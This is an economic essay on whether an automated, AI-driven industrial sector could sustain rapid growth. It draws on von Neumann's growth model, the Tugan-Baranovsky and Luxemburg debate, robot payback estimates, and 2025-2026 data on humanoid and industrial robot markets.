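Consumption slows growth in this kind of calculation. If the owners of the 100 machines take half of the 90 extra machines out of production for their own use, growth falls from 90 to 45 per cent. HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, part of an online history of economic thought, gives the general rule that the economy grows at the rate of profit multiplied by the share of profits that owners save.

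This is the reverse of the worry that growth will stop for lack of consumers. The two views differ because von Neumann assumed that owners invest everything they don't consume. Under that assumption, total demand stays the same when owners consume less, because they spend the money on machines instead. Total demand falls if they hold on to the money.

How much owners would save depends on their patience and on how much they value extra consumption. Binder uses a standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

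growth rate = (von Neumann rate − discount rate) / η

The discount rate measures how much less people care about consumption a year from now than consumption today, partly because a catastrophe might prevent them from enjoying it. The other parameter, η (eta), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With η at 1.5, someone whose consumption has doubled values an extra dollar of it about 35 per cent as much as before. Binder cites estimates of η from about 1 to 2. If the discount rate is close to zero, people reinvest half of net output when η is 2 and practically all of it when η is 1.

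His illustrative results correspond to an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent. With a von Neumann rate of 0.95, growth is (0.95 − 0.10) / 1.5, or 0.57 a year, and output doubles every 1.2 years. With the lower rate of 0.59, it doubles every 2.2 years. Binder's article for a general audience gives a simpler version, in which an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods and services to people. After five years, both would be eight times as large. Heavy reinvestment therefore need not cause long hardship, at least for people who own the machines or receive a share of what they make.

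Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to start growing at these rates. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the changeover with a simpler set of 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides where to invest, and consumption stays at its present level. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as a guide to the size of the economy. If existing plants run round the clock, utility output doubles after 2.4 years, quadruples by 3.8 years and reaches eight times its original level by 4.9 years. With today's working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. With plants running round the clock but realistic construction delays, it takes about four years.

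In the fast version of this path, investment passes 60 per cent of GDP by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. Binder says that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long, so he also models cases in which it rises after a year's delay. When consumption rises quickly, the first doubling still takes only about 3.2 years. It takes 3.8 years if the economy saves at roughly today's rate, and under six even if people consume 80 per cent of GDP. Saving more than about 70 per cent brings no further gain, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster.

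These results are good evidence that ordinary consumption would leave enough output for rapid growth. But they don't show whether there would be enough customers, because a planner in the model sends each machine where it is most useful and no firm has to sell anything.

Binder expects the boom to begin with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would at first raise the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories than before. If he is right, a maker of machine tools would have more orders than it could fill in the first few years. But the sector's suppliers would also raise their prices while it still bought a great deal from people, and investors would have to cover much of the bill. A shortage of buyers would become a danger later, when the new factories had caught up with the orders.

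### Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg

Economists first had this argument about steam engines. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, who began publishing his views in 1894, started from diagrams in Marx's *Capital* that divide industry into firms making means of production, such as machines and materials, and firms making consumer goods. He concluded that the size of the market does not depend on how much people consume. *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (Bukharin, 1925) quotes a passage in which he accepts that demand for consumer goods falls when a machine replaces a worker. But he argued that demand for means of production rises to make up for it. In his view, a general glut could arise only if industries produced in the wrong proportions, as when the steel mills in the earlier example make more than the machine factories can use.

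Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German Marxist, devoted a chapter of *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) to Tugan-Baranovsky. She complained that he had mistaken Marx's diagram for a solution when it only stated the problem. The diagram shows how many machines each industry must build for the whole to grow, but it gives capitalists no reason to think that the extra output will sell. If mines expand to supply steelworks, which expand to supply machine-builders, which expand to supply mines, then "we are running in circles", as she put it. She thought Tugan-Baranovsky had merely revived the doctrine, associated with Jean-Baptiste Say, that supply creates its own demand. She argued that capitalists need buyers who are neither capitalists nor their workers, such as peasants and the inhabitants of colonies.

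Luxemburg replied that such growth is pointless and that it cannot be profitable for lack of buyers. The first objection matters little to a firm, which can earn as much by selling lathes to a lathe-maker as by selling bread. The second is more serious, but if she meant that sales and purchases cannot balance, the two-industry example shows that she was wrong, because every machine and every tonne of steel in it is sold at a profit. The example does not explain why the buyers would keep buying.

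Bukharin thought Luxemburg had underestimated how far an economy could grow by building more machinery. But he also argued, against Tugan-Baranovsky, that production has to be in proportion to consumption, as well as balanced between industries. A steelworks that expands to supply a cannery has expanded too much if nobody buys the tinned fish. This was a good objection in 1925, when nearly every chain of production eventually led to consumer goods and every mill needed workers, who had to eat. It is weaker for an automated sector, where ore can be made into steel and the steel into robots that mine more ore.

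The Polish economist Michał Kalecki gave the most useful answer to both in 1967. *Short Note on the Supermultiplier* (2020) explains his argument that Tugan-Baranovsky was right that a capitalist economy could in principle grow steadily without more consumption, because its aim is profit rather than satisfying needs. This requires capitalists to put all their savings into new capital goods. A tacit pact among them could in principle achieve this, but real firms have no such pact and each decides for itself.

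Some modern readers place Luxemburg closer to Kalecki than her talk of outside buyers suggests. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) interprets her as a theorist of too little investment, who thought crises come from the imbalances that rapid accumulation creates rather than from low consumption as such.

Tugan-Baranovsky had come close to stating the condition himself. In a passage that Luxemburg quotes, he imagines managers who know total demand and can move labour and capital freely between industries. Supply would then never exceed demand, "however low the level of social consumption". The planner in Binder's model of the changeover has roughly the same knowledge and control. A planner can keep a machine-building economy growing without consumers, but it is unclear whether separate owners would do the same.

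### Whether all production has to end in a human want

The reader who asked who would buy a car every other day concluded that as long as people stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as they want more things.

One reply compared the situation to landing on an alien planet and building ever larger automated factories, as in the computer game Factorio. The factories can double whether or not the planet's native creatures want what they make. This describes the physical process correctly and matches von Neumann's mathematics. It does not fully answer the objection, because the game has a player who enjoys building factories. The objector pointed out that the original condition was that humans keep control, and asked whether whoever controlled the AI would really start building giant structures in space.

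The better version of the reply is that people can want a factory now for what it will make later. If the owners of the 100 machines take out all 90 extra machines each year, starting now, they get 90 a year forever. If they instead reinvest everything for five years, they have almost 2,500 machines and can then take out more than 2,200 a year. They could equally have the machines build houses or hospitals. The turnpike theorem, a mathematical result, generalizes this. Whatever goods a planner finally wants, the best long-term plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to those goods near the end. Production therefore doesn't have to be circular in the way Luxemburg described, because it can end in something people want even if nearly all of it goes into machines for years.

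However, waiting is worthwhile only if there is something the owners will want 25 times as much of. If a small group owns the machines, its desire for houses and yachts may run out, and further growth would then require another motive or more people with a claim on the output.

Another reply was that owners might fight economic or military arms races with one another, or want to remake the world to suit an ideology or a religion, and that there is no limit to how expensive such projects can get. The objector agreed that this was possible but thought it a very particular scenario, and hardly what people mean when they say that the economy will double every month.

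Rivalry between states is a plausible assumption, though the joke about the statues is fair. In their section on why speed matters, Davidson and Hadshar expect rival states to compete to develop the military technologies that an industrial explosion would make possible. A state in an arms race wants more than its rival has, so no fixed amount is enough. But the objector is right that forecasters who rely on rivalry should say so, because if growth depends on it, a peaceful world might grow much more slowly than a hostile one.

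### What keeps owners reinvesting

In von Neumann's economy, a machine earns 90 per cent a year only while the factories are busy, and they are busy only while other owners are expanding. This makes a machine-building economy fragile. Owners who have 100 machines and plan to grow by 90 per cent order 100 new ones, 90 for expansion and 10 to replace those that wear out. If they become nervous and plan to grow by 45 per cent, they order 55, which leaves nearly half of the machine-building capacity idle. Returns then fall, which seems to confirm the owners' caution and gives them a reason to cut their orders again.

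Economists call this Harrod instability, after Roy Harrod, and the *Short Note on the Supermultiplier* interprets Kalecki's paper as a contribution on how to overcome it. Ordinary economies are much less prone to it. If an economy growing at 3 per cent has the same rate of wear, halving its planned growth reduces orders for machines by only about 12 per cent, and most of its workers make consumer goods. Even in ordinary economies, a fall in equipment orders can deepen a recession, and the effect would be far larger in an economy whose output was three-fifths construction, machinery, metals and the like.

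Binder argues that competition would drive reinvestment. When returns are high, anyone who invests more will outgrow those who invest less within a few years. In his example, two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other half, the first will have about twice the production of the second after two years. Restraint in investing would therefore be unstable, which he also discussed in his interview with Moorhouse. He expects firms competing for market share and individuals competing for status to behave the same way.

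This argument is convincing for states, since a government that fears a neighbour can keep building at a loss. For firms, it depends on returns staying high. Competition can push firms to invest more than is profitable, but a firm that loses money on every sale eventually runs out of lenders, whatever its market share. Competition led to this kind of overinvestment in Chinese solar manufacturing, and polysilicon production then fell for the first time in 12 years.

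A company or state that owned the mines, mills and robot factories could expand them together without needing an agreement with other firms or risking that a customer would back out. Internal demand is thus most dependable where ownership is most concentrated, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for anyone worried about the concentration of power. Long-term contracts between steelmakers and robot-builders would partly solve the problem by making each less exposed to changes in the other's plans, but they would not help if both had misjudged what the robots would be used for.

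China is the nearest thing to a test of investment-led growth in a large modern economy. It has invested roughly 40 per cent of its GDP for most of the past two decades, while private investment in the United States is about 18 per cent of GDP, and it grew very quickly for much of that time. So a country can keep consumption well below the usual share of GDP for many years, as Tugan-Baranovsky would have expected. But China's growth has slowed, and *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, a July 2025 essay, lists China, the Soviet Union and the United States among countries whose investment-led booms eventually ended.

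The essay asks why firms that run short of consumers do not simply sell to each other. It argues that investment stops when it no longer brings a return, and that until now only people have kept returns up. Cars, for example, did little for other industries directly, but they made people more mobile and therefore more productive. AI might take over this role, and corporations would then trade mainly with one another in an economy much larger than the consumer market. The claim that only people have kept returns up is speculative and hard to test.

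Binder's simpler explanation is that investment booms end because extra machines are of little use without extra workers to run them, so the return on each new factory falls. If this was the main problem in China and the Soviet Union, robots would remove it, and past booms would be a poor guide to future ones. But it was clearly not the only problem in China. Solar factories had all the workers they needed and still could not sell their panels at a profit, and developers built apartments that stood empty. China also sold a large part of its output abroad, so its industries had the outside buyers that Luxemburg thought they needed. Its experience therefore shows that a high rate of investment can last for decades, but not that factories could have been each other's only customers. Even China's investment never came near the 60 to 90 per cent of GDP in Binder's fastest scenario.

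### What internal sales cannot pay for

Suppose the coordination problem is solved and the owners of the 100 machines are happy to reinvest forever, but each new machine now needs a $2,000 control unit that only people outside the sector can make. To build 100 machines a year, the sector has to pay these people $200,000.

Internal sales cannot raise this money, so the sector has to sell some of its machines to outsiders. If outsiders will pay $20,000 for a machine, selling ten covers the bill. Another ten replace those that wear out, and the sector grows by 80 per cent a year instead of 90. If outsiders already have most of the machines they want and will pay only $5,000, the sector must sell 40, and growth falls to 50 per cent. At about $2,200, it must sell all 90 machines left after replacing worn-out ones, and growth stops.

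At that point a machine still makes 20 tonnes of steel a year, but its value to other machines does not help the sector buy from suppliers who have no use for a machine.

According to the reply about the alien planet, if the native creatures are sitting on resources that the factories need, the builder can give them some of the product in exchange, or trick them, push them out or kill them. Where laws and property rights are enforced, exchange is the only option, and its terms depend on how much people outside the sector want robots, manufactured goods and AI services once these are cheap.

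## Demand for robots

A firm buys a robot so that it can stop paying someone to do the same work. How much it will pay depends on local wages, on how much of the job the robot can do, and on what it costs to get the robot working on site. As a rule of thumb, the highest price worth paying is

(wages saved each year − running costs each year) × years the firm will wait for its money − installation cost

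MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a German institute that studies China, cites a Chinese brokerage's estimate that a humanoid robot becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or about $24,000. The brokerage assumes that a worker costs about 80,000 yuan a year, that buyers want their money back in two years, and that the robot does one person's work. But the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. At that efficiency, a robot working one shift would save 40,000 yuan a year and be worth 80,000 yuan, so it would have to work two shifts to be worth 160,000.

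The same robot should be worth roughly four times as much to an American factory as to a Chinese one, because American production workers earn about four times as much. Their average pay was $50,090 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Installation costs weaken the effect of price cuts on demand. Suppose an American factory pays $30,000 for a robot, another $30,000 to install it and $10,000 a year to run it, and saves $50,000 a year in wages. The factory gains $40,000 a year and recovers its $60,000 in 18 months. Even if the robot were free, the factory would need nine months to recover the cost of installation. Halving the robot's price cuts the upfront cost by only a quarter, so sales respond less than they would if robots arrived ready to work.

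### Two estimates of the payback time

Binder gives a robot's payback time as about six weeks, while Davidson and Hadshar calculate five months in their Forethought paper. Both figures are for a robot that can do any physical job as well as a person.

| | Binder | Davidson and Hadshar |
|---|---|---|
| Human pay | $30 an hour | About $40,000 a year |
| Robot's working time | All 8,760 hours of the year | Three times a person's |
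| Robot's output per hour | Same as a person's | Twice the average person's |
| Value of a year's work | About $260,000 | About $240,000 |
| Cost of the robot | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Payback time | About six weeks | About five months |

The two yearly values are close, although Binder assumes higher pay and longer hours while Davidson and Hadshar assume a more productive robot. Almost all the difference in payback time comes from the robot's price. Davidson and Hadshar use a price within their 2025 range for humanoids, $30,000 to $150,000. Binder assumes mass production, reasoning that a humanoid needs much the same materials and parts as a car.

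Binder considers his value conservative, because an employer also pays for a human worker's benefits, breaks, management and safety. But the value assumes that the robot works every hour of the year, which leaves no time for charging or repairs. Many jobs, such as serving lunch, also exist for only part of the day. If the robot worked only 2,000 hours a year, as a person does, its work would be worth $60,000 and it would take six months to pay for itself.

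Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could double in one to two years, rather than five months, for two reasons. First, the $100,000 price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the factory's owners spread its cost over many years. If they spread it over ten years today, but the stock of robots has to double in one, each robot's share of the cost is ten times as large. Second, building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two would be very expensive. Cheap AI labour in design and management might, however, halve production costs and reduce the doubling time to about a year or less.

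Robot makers would profit greatly from the gap between a payback time of months and a doubling time of a year. Buyers would want far more robots than the factories could supply, so the price could stay well above the cost of production. A firm willing to wait two years to recover its money would pay up to $520,000 for Binder's robot. If each robot contained $3,000 of bought-in inputs, selling one for $260,000 would pay for the inputs of more than 80 others.

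### Why later robots are worth less

Both estimates value a robot's work at what people earn today, when people still do nearly all of it. This is reasonable for the first thousand robots but not for the hundred-millionth. Firms would put the first robots where wages are high and work continues all night, and later ones where pay is lower or hours are shorter. Competition among robots would also lower the price of the work.

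The following figures are for a robot that costs $30,000 to make, works all year and needs no installation. The last column assumes a buyer who will wait two years.

| Value of a year's work | Value per hour | Payback time | Most the buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $260,000 | $30 | 6 weeks | $520,000 |
| $26,000 | $3 | 14 months | $52,000 |
| $15,000 | $1.70 | 2 years | $30,000 |
| $2,600 | 30 cents | 11.5 years | $5,200 |

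If the value of the work falls tenfold, to $26,000, the robot pays for itself in about 14 months and is still a good investment. Purchases would stop if the value fell to about $1.70 an hour. Well before that point, the most the maker could earn on each robot above the cost of making it shrinks, dropping from $490,000 to $22,000 in the tenfold case.

How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of demand for robot work. At an elasticity of 1.5, robots would have to do about 32 times as much work before the price of that work fell tenfold. At 0.5, they would have to do only about three times as much.

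Robots might get cheaper to make at the same time. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates in which costs across the economy as a whole halve with every three doublings of production. If robots followed that pattern, ten doublings would cut the cost of a robot to about $3,000, and a robot whose yearly work was worth $26,000 would again pay for itself in six weeks. Buyers would then keep buying, but the sector would still have to spend less per robot on inputs bought from outside.

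### How many robots it would take to fill existing jobs

The United States has good data on physical work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) gives the share of employees in each broad occupation:

| Occupational group | Share of US employment |
|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.8% |
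| Production | 5.5% |
| Construction and extraction | 4.1% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 3.9% |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 2.9% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.3% |
| Total | 34.3% |

The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts total employment at 155.5 million, so these groups contain about 53 million people. Average pay ranges from $32,150 for fast-food and counter workers to $65,360 in construction and extraction. At a rough average of $50,000, the 53 million earn about $2.7 trillion a year, a quarter of all the wages the survey covers. The number of physical jobs is higher than this, because the survey leaves out the self-employed and most farm workers. The 53 million also excludes healthcare support workers, who make up another 5.1 per cent of employment and spend much of their time helping people wash, dress and move about.

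If each robot replaced one person, filling these jobs would take 53 million robots. If robots worked around the clock at a human pace, each would replace about four people, and 13 million would be enough. At $30,000 each, the fleet would cost between $0.4 trillion and $1.6 trillion. That is less than one year of the wages it would replace, and buyers would pay it only once, apart from replacements. So if competition kept the price of robots close to their cost, most of the savings would go to the firms that used them or to those firms' customers, and the automated sector would earn little from filling about a third of American jobs.

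One billion is a round, illustrative figure for the number of physical jobs worldwide. The starting point for output is this year's humanoid shipments, which GGII, a Chinese market research firm, expects to reach almost 60,000 globally in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027*. The table shows how many times yearly output would have to double before the total number of robots made was enough for those jobs.

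| Jobs to fill | People replaced by each robot | Robots needed | Doublings of yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million (United States) | About 4 | 13 million | 7 |
| 53 million (United States) | 1 | 53 million | 9 |
| 1 billion (world, assumed) | About 4 | 240 million | 11 |
| 1 billion (world, assumed) | 1 | 1 billion | 13 |

If output doubled every year, the job market could absorb robots for roughly a decade. That is a long time for a business to grow that fast, and before the decade ended the sector might no longer need most of the inputs it buys from outside.

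Growth in demand could end abruptly. When output doubles every year, each year's production is about as large as that of all previous years combined, so half of all robots would be less than a year old when robots had filled the last job available to them. If robots last ten years, a tenth of them would need replacing each year, which would use only a fifth of the factories' capacity. Makers would have to find new uses for the other four-fifths or leave it idle.

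### Work that people do unpaid or not at all

Housework is the most obvious new use. Allan Zhang, the founder of the Shanghai robot maker Matrix Robotics, believes the hundreds of millions of homes in China are a "very large household market", according to AsiaOne's *China can build humanoids at scale* (2026). A robot that saved a family two hours of chores a day would be worth about $11,000 a year if the family valued its time at $15 an hour, so it could justify a price of $20,000 or more. But a firm that replaces a worker can pay for the robot with the wage it saves, while a family gains free time and has to find the money elsewhere. Families may also be reluctant. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told the Associated Press that humanoids have a long way to go before people are comfortable having them care for children or elderly relatives at home.

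Construction could expand because it is labour-intensive and expensive. The 6.4 million Americans in construction and extraction earn about $420 billion a year. If robots did the same work for a tenth of the cost, some of the savings would probably go into bigger houses, or into tunnels and flood defences that no city can afford today. Land and planning permission would still cost as much, which would limit growth in the places where people most want to build.

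Robots could also do work that nobody does now because it is worth less than a human wage, such as weeding a field by hand instead of spraying it, taking old appliances apart for every reusable component, or repainting a fence each spring. If robot labor cost $3 an hour, much of this work would be worthwhile. But because the work is worth less than a human wage, it would occupy many robots without supporting a high price for them.

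New uses for robots also postpone the limit only briefly, unless those uses keep multiplying as fast as the robots do. If households wanted as many robots as employers did, the market would be twice as large, and factories would fill it with one more doubling. A market ten times the original size would take just over three doublings, or a little over three years if the number of robots doubles every year.

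### Robots sold and robots kept

The automated sector would sell only some of its robots in these markets. It would keep others to run its own mines and factories, and those would bring in no outside money. A news item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange website (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid robot market to grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030, when makers would ship 446,000 units at an average of about $34,000 each. This forecast likewise counts only sales to outside customers and leaves out prototypes, robots on trial before an order, and robots that makers use themselves.

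Makers can also keep their robots and sell the robots' work. In November 2026 the logistics company GXO agreed to a plan to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids in its warehouses over four years and pay for them as a service (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Renting lets a maker collect part of the wage savings every year instead of a single payment. If the automated sector could charge half of the $2.7 trillion that American physical workers earn, it would receive more each year than from selling a fleet of 13 million robots at cost. But rival makers would soon undercut such a high rent, so renting mainly helps a sector with few owners or a long technical lead.

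### Industrial robots in 2026

Factories have bought robots for decades, mostly mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble parts at a fixed station. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before. The number in use rose 9 per cent to a record 5 million. The federation, an industry body, forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

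| Country | Installations in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Fewer than 25,000 | −8% |

Nearly all of the growth came from China. Total installations in the rest of the world hardly changed, and those in the European Union fell by 11 per cent, as Popa (2026) notes in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. In China, carmakers installed 38 per cent more robots than in 2024, and metal and machinery firms installed 44 per cent more. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the federation considers the Chinese market far from saturated but expects it to grow by only 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029.

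At 9 per cent a year, the world's stock of industrial robots would take eight years to double. This is healthy growth for an established industry, but far slower than an industrial explosion.

### Who buys humanoids

Sales of humanoids are growing much faster, though from a tiny base. Makers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 alone, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another research firm, IDC, put the half-year figure close to 25,000, with about 78 per cent of them in China, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Chinese companies made practically all the humanoids shipped in those six months, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global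 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

Few of these robots replace workers. Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19 per cent greeted or guided customers, 13 per cent went to factories and 5 per cent to warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories were installing more than 300,000 industrial robots every six months. According to Eastmoney's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more shipments in the third quarter, and most of the increase came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places rather than from robots in factories or warehouses.

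Governments and state-owned companies are important buyers. AsiaOne cites Morgan Stanley's finding that robot orders in 2025 totalled more than two billion yuan and that state-owned enterprises placed many of them, for use in power plants, data centres and entertainment. MERICS reports that some provinces and cities subsidise up to 30 per cent of the cost of automation projects or offer discounts on humanoids.

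Robots also go to centres that train other robots. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (Reuters, 2026) describes one in Liuzhou, for which the regional government bought humanoids and related equipment from UBTech under an $18 million contract. People wearing headsets guide the robots through tasks such as sorting crates and making coffee, to produce recordings that the centre can sell as training data. A novice may need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50. Staff told Reuters that the centre depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit. Such purchases count as sales, but their value depends on whether later robots turn out to be useful.

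### Falling prices and the expected shakeout

Chinese makers can already build more humanoids than they can sell. Matrix Robotics told the Associated Press in June that it could deliver 5,000 of its $99,000 robots this year, but it had about 1,000 orders and had made only a few hundred. In 2025, the Chinese government counted more than 140 domestic humanoid makers with over 330 models, and officials publicly warned of a possible bubble.

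Competition has cut prices much faster than production costs. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives figures from Unitree, one of the two largest makers:

| | 2023 | First three quarters of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average selling price | 593,000 yuan | 167,000 yuan | −72% |
| Average production cost | 73,200 yuan | 62,200 yuan | −15% |

Unitree sold its robots for about eight times their production cost in 2023 and less than three times in 2025. Some of this decline may reflect a shift towards smaller models, and Unitree also has to pay for research out of its markup. Even so, the decline fits the pattern of early robots earning large margins and later ones earning less.

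The price war has spread to components. Liao (2026) reports in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* that the cost of dexterous hands has halved, while high-precision parts have held their price better. Only a few companies can make some of these parts. According to MERICS, for example, three German and Japanese firms supply 90 per cent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. Chinese makers also depend on Nvidia for chips and software. A fast-growing robot industry would buy these parts, chips and software from other companies, and they seem to be the hardest inputs to make cheaper.

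GGII expects the price war to continue in 2027, with the average price of humanoids taller than 1.6 metres falling from 268,000 yuan this year to 234,000 (about $35,000). If prices kept falling at that rate, they would reach the brokerage's threshold of 160,000 yuan around 2030. A robot that still worked at half a person's speed for one shift a day would not be worth its price until about 2035.

Zheng Liyang, GGII's general manager, predicts that the industry will have its first major shakeout in 2027, and that more than 15 per cent of companies will close or find a buyer within three years. He blames fragmented demand, the lack of a "killer" application and tighter financing. Chinese humanoid makers raised 81.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, about eight times GGII's forecast for the value of the country's humanoid market this year, but investors became more cautious in the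 fourth quarter.

The leading companies are doing much better than this suggests. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, earned nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of the year, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025. Unitree's revenue rose by 56 per cent in the first nine months and its net profit almost quadrupled. So far, the biggest makers have increased their revenue while cutting prices, although new buyers and better robots also contributed to the growth.

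### Limited demand or limited ability

Whether humanoid sales in 2026 were weak depends partly on which forecast is used. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected about 28,000 sales in China. GGII had expected more than 60,000 at the start of the year and now expects just over 50,000. By either forecast the industry is growing quickly, but it lacks customers who want humanoids to do ordinary jobs.

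The present glut has two possible explanations. If firms do not want much more robot labour, a growing automated sector will produce a far larger glut. If they want the labour but today's robots cannot supply it, the present glut is weak evidence of how many capable robots they would buy.

Prices strongly support the second explanation. GGII's figures imply that the average humanoid sold in China this year costs about 200,000 yuan ($30,000), which is the cost that Binder assumes, though the average includes many small robots. If such a robot could also do the $260,000 of work a year in his calculation, factory owners in high-wage countries would want one immediately, and makers would have long waiting lists instead of spare capacity. Current humanoids therefore cannot yet do as much work as he assumes.

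People in the industry agree. Tang Wenbin, who runs a Chinese robotics company, complained at a conference in March that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working". Half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that humanoids lack the intelligence for general-purpose work and struggle when a task departs from its routine. Zheng attributes this year's shortfall to slow deployment, immature supply chains and hands that need more development. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) concludes that the next test is whether robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify mass production. GXO's order also depends on successful trials, so the company is willing to buy if the robots work.

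The location of buyers also suggests that saving wages is not the main reason to buy a humanoid. More than three-quarters of humanoids go to China, where state support is generous and wages are lower than in the United States. If saving wages were the main reason, American firms should be the most eager buyers, because each robot would save them several times as much. Trade barriers and distance from the makers may explain part of this pattern, but they seem unlikely to stop American firms from buying a machine that paid for itself in six weeks.

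Industrial robots are a more worrying precedent, because they already work reliably. Japan has an ageing population and a long history of using robots, but installations there fell by 19 per cent in 2025, and the federation does not expect a major recovery soon. Demand depends heavily on whether carmakers and electronics firms are building new production lines. A factory with enough welding arms has no reason to buy more, however cheap they become. AsiaOne points out that many factories with robotic arms may not need many humanoids either.

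But a welding arm can do only a few of the tasks in the table of American occupations, and engineers have to plan a production line around it. A robot that could move from welding to stocking shelves or cleaning offices would have a far larger market, and its owner could give it other work when car sales fell. So the slow growth of industrial robots is mainly evidence about specialized machines that are expensive to install. It is still a warning that a fall in price alone will not create a mass market, and that robot makers may have to survive several years of weak sales to employers before their products are good enough to do the work.

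## Demand for manufactured goods

If the sector could not sell enough robots, it could still sell the goods robots make, which is a far larger market. According to the World Bank, manufacturing added roughly $16 trillion of value worldwide in 2023, about 15 per cent of world GDP. But many buyers in rich countries already have most of the clothes, lamps and cars they want. The long price histories of those goods show how sales and sellers' income changed as prices fell.

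### Who buys manufactured goods now

Households are the main buyers of finished goods. US households spent about $6 trillion on goods in 2024, while businesses spent about $1.5 trillion on equipment, according to the national accounts. Both figures include imports, and the household figure also includes retailers' margins and some goods not made in factories, such as fresh fruit.

Factories also sell steel, cloth, chips and other inputs to factories that use them to make other goods, so these sales depend on what happens further down the supply chain. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, traced American cloth consumption from the early nineteenth century but had to stop in 1995. By then Americans were buying so many clothes sewn abroad from foreign cloth that US cloth sales no longer reflected what people wore.

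Binder puts consumption at about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. In his fast-growing economy, consumption would be only about a fifth of output, but sales between factories would bring in no outside money. An automated sector that needed to pay its suppliers would have to get most of the money from consumers, directly or through other firms, unless governments placed very large orders.

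### Why demand levels off

*AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) explains satiation with an 1844 idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit. People have several uses for the same good and value some more than others. As stone gets cheaper, builders first use it in place of brick and later pave roads with it. Demand at any price is the number of uses worth more than that price.

Suppose a town has 100 uses for a bolt of cloth. The best is worth $100, the next $99, and so on down to $1.

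| Price of a bolt | Bolts sold | Mill's revenue | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | $1,600 | 4 |
| $50 | 50 | $2,500 | 1 |
| $20 | 80 | $1,600 | 0.25 |
| $5 | 95 | $475 | 0.05 |

Price cuts increase the mill's revenue until the town has cloth for half of its uses, after which further cuts reduce revenue. Once the price is below $50, the mill can no longer double the amount of cloth it supplies to the town, even by giving it away.

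In general, let F(p) be the fraction of uses worth less than the price p, and f(p) the density of uses worth almost exactly p. The elasticity is

p × f(p) / (1 − F(p))

Bessen proves that if the values consumers place on a product's uses follow a normal, lognormal, exponential or uniform distribution, the price elasticity of demand is above one at high prices and below one at low prices. The constant elasticities in the earlier budget calculations therefore favored the automated sector. Elasticity can stay at three however cheap a product becomes only if every price cut opens up a far larger set of new uses.

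### Light

Artificial light has one of the longest price records of any good. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) estimated the price and consumption of light in Britain over three centuries. They measured light in lumen-hours to compare candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs, and drew partly on Nordhaus's earlier work on how much light each kind of lamp gives off. A wax candle produces about 13 lumens and a sixty-watt bulb about 700.

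The first two columns of figures below are theirs, in year-2000 pounds. The last column is spending per person (price times quantity) divided by their income figures.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours used per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | 1,300 | £19 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
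| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

In 1800 the average person used as much light in a day as one wax candle gives in 15 minutes. By 2000 that had risen to what ten 60-watt bulbs give in five hours, including light in streets, shops and offices.

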